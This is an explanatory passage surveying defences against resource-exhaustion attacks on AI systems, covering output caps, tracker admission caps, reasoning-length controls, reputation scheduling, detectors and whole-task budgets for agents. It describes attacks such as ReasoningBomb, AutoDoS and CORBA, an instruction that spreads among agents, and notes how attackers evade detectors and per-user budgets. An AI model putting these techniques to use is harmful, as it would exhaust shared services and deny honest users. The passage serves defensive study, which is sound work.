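A cut-off at 2,000 tokens limits the output of an attack that would have produced 16,384, reducing its amplification factor in tokens from 55 to 6.7. A cut-off at the 99.9th percentile would reject only 10 honest requests a day, but it would let every attack run longer.

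An energy cut-off is a worse trade-off for image classifiers. Some subjects consistently produce dense activations, so the cut-off would keep rejecting pictures of them, and the attack it prevents adds only a few percent to energy use.

### Limits on what enters and on what leaves

A limit can also apply to one stage of a system instead of the whole request. In their survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An admission cap limits the work entering a compute-heavy stage, such as the number of boxes an object detector passes to NMS, the step that removes duplicates. An emission cap limits only the results leaving the stage.

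Suppose a detector produces 20,000 candidate boxes that don't overlap. The table shows how many comparisons NMS makes under different limits.

| Limit | Comparisons | Boxes passed on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 million | 20,000 |
| 10 boxes may leave, applied at the end | 200 million | 10 |
| 10 boxes may leave, and NMS stops at the tenth | 180,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 boxes may enter | 500,000 | up to 1,000 |

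Common software works as in the second row, so the 10-box cap recommended in EVADE does not reduce the work NMS does. The cap does help the tracker, at least within a single frame, because it reduced the number of boxes leaving NMS under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. But 10 was the largest number of objects in any test image, and a busy street can easily contain more.

A language model takes one decode step for every output token, so a limit on output tokens also bounds the number of steps in generation. It doesn't bound prefill, so the operator needs a separate limit on prompt length.

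Some software limits processing time instead. Gu and colleagues give the example of Ultralytics, a widely used package for YOLO detectors, which skips the remaining pictures in a batch once a time limit has passed. This bounds the delay directly, but the skipped pictures get no result.

Another idea is to make NMS take the same time for every picture. An attacker would then have nothing to gain, but every ordinary picture would have to take about as long as the worst one. The idea also remains largely untested. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *TrackShield* that the code released with the proposal implements an attack that exploits variable timing, not the defence.

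### TrackShield: an admission cap inside the tracker

Since SlowTrack's false tracks build up from frame to frame, TrackShield puts its limits inside the tracker.

The tracker in the main experiments, ByteTrack, matches tracks with boxes in three stages per frame. Before each stage, TrackShield admits only a fixed number of tracks and boxes, preferring long-established tracks and confident boxes. Gu and colleagues set these numbers at the 99th percentile of what clean frames of the same video needed, plus a margin of 1 percent. The caps allow

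24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564

pairs of tracks and boxes per frame, however many false boxes the attacker creates. Without them, 1,678 tracks and the 500 boxes that the detector may keep would make about 839,000 pairs.

Two further measures depend on a monitor that compares figures such as the number of tracks and the rate of new ones with their recent normal values. When a frame looks abnormal, TrackShield accepts at most 15 new tracks. When at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, it also deletes tracks that show two of three suspicious signs: being very new, having few matches or having low confidence.

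The table shows results on a Jetson AGX Orin. The fourth column gives the 99th-percentile time per frame for the whole camera system.

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Tracking time | Whole system, 99th percentile | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.9 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor-based measures only | 365.0 | 44.2 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
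| Attack, admission caps only | 489.7 | 12.6 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The admission caps alone remove most of the delay. They keep surplus tracks out of the matching but don't delete them, so the number of stored tracks kept growing during the test. The tracker still has to predict where each stored track will move, and the bound of 564 pairs doesn't cover that work. Deleting tracks cut the time from 12.6 to 6.3 milliseconds.

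The defended system runs on time but detects almost no real objects. In a separate accuracy test, the undefended tracker missed 8,263 of 12,075 real objects, counted frame by frame, and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, it reported only 36 false objects but missed 12,047 real ones. Gu and colleagues argue that timely output, even if poor, gives monitoring and fallback systems a chance to respond. The alarm must reach those systems, however, because a nearly empty list of tracks might otherwise look like an empty road.

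Without an attack, TrackShield made tracking about a third slower (4.4 milliseconds instead of 3.3) and lowered the main accuracy score from 57.6 to 56.5. A more sensitive monitor reduced the score to 17.4 because it treated nearly every frame as abnormal and deleted all new tracks, including real ones. Each of the six caps should affect only about 1 percent of ordinary frames, but together they removed something in 11.2 percent of the ordinary frames in the accuracy test.

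In an experiment with another tracker, BoT-SORT, TrackShield reduced the tracking time under attack from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame, which is still too slow for driving. About 10.85 seconds of the remaining time went to re-identification, which the caps don't limit because it compares the appearance of every box before the boxes reach them. An attacker who knew about TrackShield could target that step, but the tests used only attacks prepared against an undefended system.

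A cap at the entrance to the tracker would also limit re-identification. The survey reports a test of such a cap against TrackFlood, the attack on trackers behind newer detectors. The cap limited the whole system's slowdown to a factor of 1.01 to 1.03, but with one detector it let through only 42 percent of the detections on clean frames.

### Controls on reasoning, ranked by guarantee

The controls on the length of a model's reasoning differ in what they guarantee. This ranking follows the one by Gu and colleagues.

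| Control | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The software stops generation at a set number of tokens | No response exceeds the limit |
| Statistical stopping rule | Conformal Thinking | A limit on risk, if the method's assumptions hold |
| Trained brevity | CoT-Valve | None, only shorter reasoning in tests |
| Instruction to be brief | Concise CoT, TALE | None, and the model may ignore it |

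Conformal Thinking stops a model's reasoning when the model seems confident enough or when more reasoning seems unlikely to help. Guarantees for such stopping rules usually depend on new requests resembling those used to set the rule, and an attacker will try to send requests that don't.

CoT-Valve adjusts a model's weights along a single direction that controls how long it reasons. On school arithmetic, it cut the average reasoning from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Concise CoT instructs the model to be concise, which cut responses by about 48 percent with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. Both save money on ordinary requests, but nobody seems to have shown that either withstands attacks such as ReasoningBomb or OverThink, and a user's prompt can contradict Concise CoT's instruction.

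Only the hard limit gives a firm bound. A limit of 4,096 tokens would reduce ReasoningBomb's average output from 16 times that of short factual questions to at most 3.5 times. But the competition problems in the same test took nearly 12,000 tokens on average, so the limit would also cut off many solutions to legitimate problems.

Gu and colleagues prefer budgets that adapt to the difficulty of the question. An attacker can exploit these by making a question look difficult, roughly as ReasoningBomb's puzzles do, so an adaptive budget still needs a fixed maximum.

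### PD3F: scheduling by reputation

A server can also decide whose requests to run first. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each user on how their earlier requests behaved. Some of the same researchers had built the AutoDoS attack.

After each request, the system records its running time, peak memory, peak GPU use and the lengths of the prompt and the answer. It then calculates two numbers, one for how the load compares with that of an average honest request and one for how the profile compares, for instance whether a short prompt led to a long run. The user's score rises if both numbers are normal and falls in proportion to the load if both are abnormal. The server gives priority to the users with the highest scores.

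The score also sets a soft limit on the length of the user's next answer:

soft limit = L_min + (S/S₀) × (L_max − L_min)

Here S is the user's score, S₀ the score of a new user, L_max the output limit and L_min twice the average length of an answer. With an average answer of 256 tokens and an output limit of 4,096, a user whose score has halved gets a soft limit of 2,304 tokens. Beyond that point, the software makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, especially if the text repeats itself, but only L_max strictly limits the length of the answer.

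Zhang and colleagues report that under attack, PD3F raised the number of honest requests completed per minute by up to 500 percent over a server that takes requests in order of arrival. Gains in total throughput varied a lot between models. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 0.63 to 1.64 requests per minute, but on Qwen2.5-72B only from 0.44 to 0.54. (The paper gives these figures as requests per second, but they match its running times only as requests per minute.)

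These results probably overstate the benefit for a modern service. Zhang and colleagues ran one request at a time, which they say maximised the effectiveness of the defence. A single long answer then delays every request behind it, whereas under continuous batching it takes up only one of many slots in the batch.

They also say that performance without an attack is comparable to ordinary scheduling. This holds for five of the six models, which took between 20 percent less and 5 percent more time, but the sixth, Llama-3.1-70B, took 67 percent longer.

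PD3F can evaluate a request only after running it, and new users start with a full score. An attacker with many accounts could use each one until its score drops, then switch to the next. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this, but the survey by Gu and colleagues describes such a test for a related defence against GateDrain, an attack that pushes extra work from small devices to a shared cloud service.

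That defence gives each source its own budget. When the attacker used many false identities, each stayed within its budget, but together they overloaded the service. The 99th-percentile delay for honest users was about 1.7 seconds. Adding a shared budget for all untrusted requests cut this delay to 85 milliseconds, but it also raised the share of requests refused from 2.8 to 52.1 percent for honest users who had not proved their identity.

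### Detecting an attack

Limits and quotas restrict honest users along with attackers. A detector could avoid this if it accurately picked out the attackers' requests.

Activation density is the obvious signal for image classifiers, but on ResNet-18, any threshold low enough to catch most of the crafted images would also flag most of the dense ordinary photographs that Müller and Quiring picked from ImageNet. Those photographs averaged a density of 0.680, slightly more than images from the gradient search. A monitor might still detect a long run of unusually dense images from one source.

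A common check for text is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts it. Strings of unrelated fragments score high. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary requests had a perplexity of 14.6 and prompts from a gradient search had 5,104, so a filter would easily separate them. But AutoDoS prompts scored 3.4, making them more predictable than the ordinary requests, and a filter for strange text would let them through.

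Three models also judged whether a request was an attack. Given the prompt, they detected every AutoDoS attack but none of the requests that triggered a poisoned model, since those look ordinary. Given the output, they detected all the poisoned answers but at most half of the AutoDoS ones. Using both checks would cover both attacks but would require extra model calls for every request.

Repetition checks can catch an answer that is stuck in a loop, but they work less well against reasoning attacks, in which the text keeps changing. Gu and colleagues, who developed the ReasoningBomb attack, report that 99.8 percent of its puzzles evaded a detector that examined the input, 98.7 percent evaded one that examined the output, and 98.4 percent evaded the two combined. They also chose the detectors, so better detectors may exist.

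Even a better detector would encounter legitimate requests that look like attacks. On DeepSeek-R1, ReasoningBomb's puzzles used only 1.2 times as many tokens as competition problems, and both are readable puzzles that make the model try several approaches.

Attacks are also likely to be rare, so even a good detector will produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 98 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest requests. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are hostile, the detector flags 98 attacks and 999 honest requests, so about 10 out of 11 alarms are false. The 99 percent precision that Zhang and colleagues report for PD3F also depends on the mix of requests in their test and would be lower on a service with few attacks.

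A detector that is wrong most of the time can still be useful if the system doesn't automatically refuse flagged requests. The system could move them to a slower queue instead, or an engineer could review accounts with many alarms. Detection can also reveal a cause that a limit would hide, such as a poisoned document that makes every user's answer run to the maximum length.

### Cleaning inputs and training against attacks

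Some attacks slow a model by making small changes to a picture. Compressing, resizing or blurring the picture before it reaches the network may remove those changes. Gu and colleagues report that random resizing cut NMS time on an attacked YOLOv5 model by 90 percent. Another method, DefQ, changes JPEG compression settings to remove the patterns that DeepSloth adds, and at least 85 percent of pictures then left the network early again.

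An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can account for it when searching for an attack input. If the step is random, the attacker averages over many versions of it, and if it has no usable gradient, the attacker uses an approximation. In an experiment with GateDrain, such attacks defeated all twelve cleaning methods tested, including JPEG compression, blurring and random resizing, and at least 99.8 percent of the attacked pictures still went to the cloud. DefQ's developers had expected such methods to withstand adaptive attacks.

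This kind of cleaning also does little to protect a language model, because the attack often lies in the requested task. For example, a puzzle is just as hard after it has been reworded.

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, so it doesn't depend on removing the attacker's changes. In one case it raised the speed of an attacked detector on a Jetson Orin NX from 13 to 43 frames per second. In a 12-layer BERT with early exits, it lowered the average exit point for attacked texts from layer 11.5 to between 6.1 and 6.4, about where ordinary texts exit. However, accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 8 to 18 percentage points, a loss similar to the one Hong and colleagues found when they trained an image classifier to resist DeepSloth.

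Such results measure average behaviour against the attacks tested. They don't set a maximum, so a stronger search may still find inputs that make the network run in full.

### A budget for an agent's whole task

Separate limits don't add up to a limit on an agent's whole run, and the total can grow even faster than in the *Beyond Max Tokens* attack if agents call other agents. If each agent can call three more, and this continues for four levels below the first, the number of responses is

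1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

With an output limit of 4,096 tokens, the agents can produce about 496,000 tokens in total while every response stays within its limit. If agents can pass an instruction back to agents that have already handled it, there may be no last level. Gu and colleagues mention an attack called CORBA that spreads an instruction through a group of agents this way and keeps them exchanging meaningless messages.

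Bounding a task's total use would require all its calls to draw on one allowance. Before each call, the software would set aside enough for the prompt and the longest permitted answer, then afterwards return what the call didn't use. Otherwise, two agents working at the same time could both use the same remaining 10,000 tokens. Retries, tool replies and calls to other agents would have to count towards the total. Safety checks would have to count too, because an attack cited by Gu and colleagues traps the checking model in long reasoning.

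An allowance measured only in tokens wouldn't be enough, since a tool can take a long time or cost money without producing many of them. It would also need to limit time, the number of calls and how deeply calls can be nested. The system also needs a planned response for when the allowance runs out, such as returning a partial result or asking the user whether to continue.

As with PD3F, many small tasks together could still overload a shared machine, so the operator would also need to limit their total. Gu and colleagues found no defence in the research they reviewed that was shown to bound hostile work across a whole system.

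### What official guidance asks for

OWASP's 2025 top-ten list for language-model applications recommends defences against "unbounded consumption" that include checks on input size, rate limits and quotas for each user, timeouts for resource-intensive operations and monitoring for unusual use. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists denial of service and running up a victim's costs as separate techniques, and its countermeasures include restricting the number of queries. NIST's 2025 taxonomy mainly supplies a common vocabulary.

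Limits on the number of queries are necessary, since no limit on a single request can stop an attacker who sends millions of them. But they don't bound the computation each query uses. A quota of 3,000 messages a month still allows about 49 million output tokens if each answer can be 16,384 tokens long. A quota in tokens would bound the total directly.
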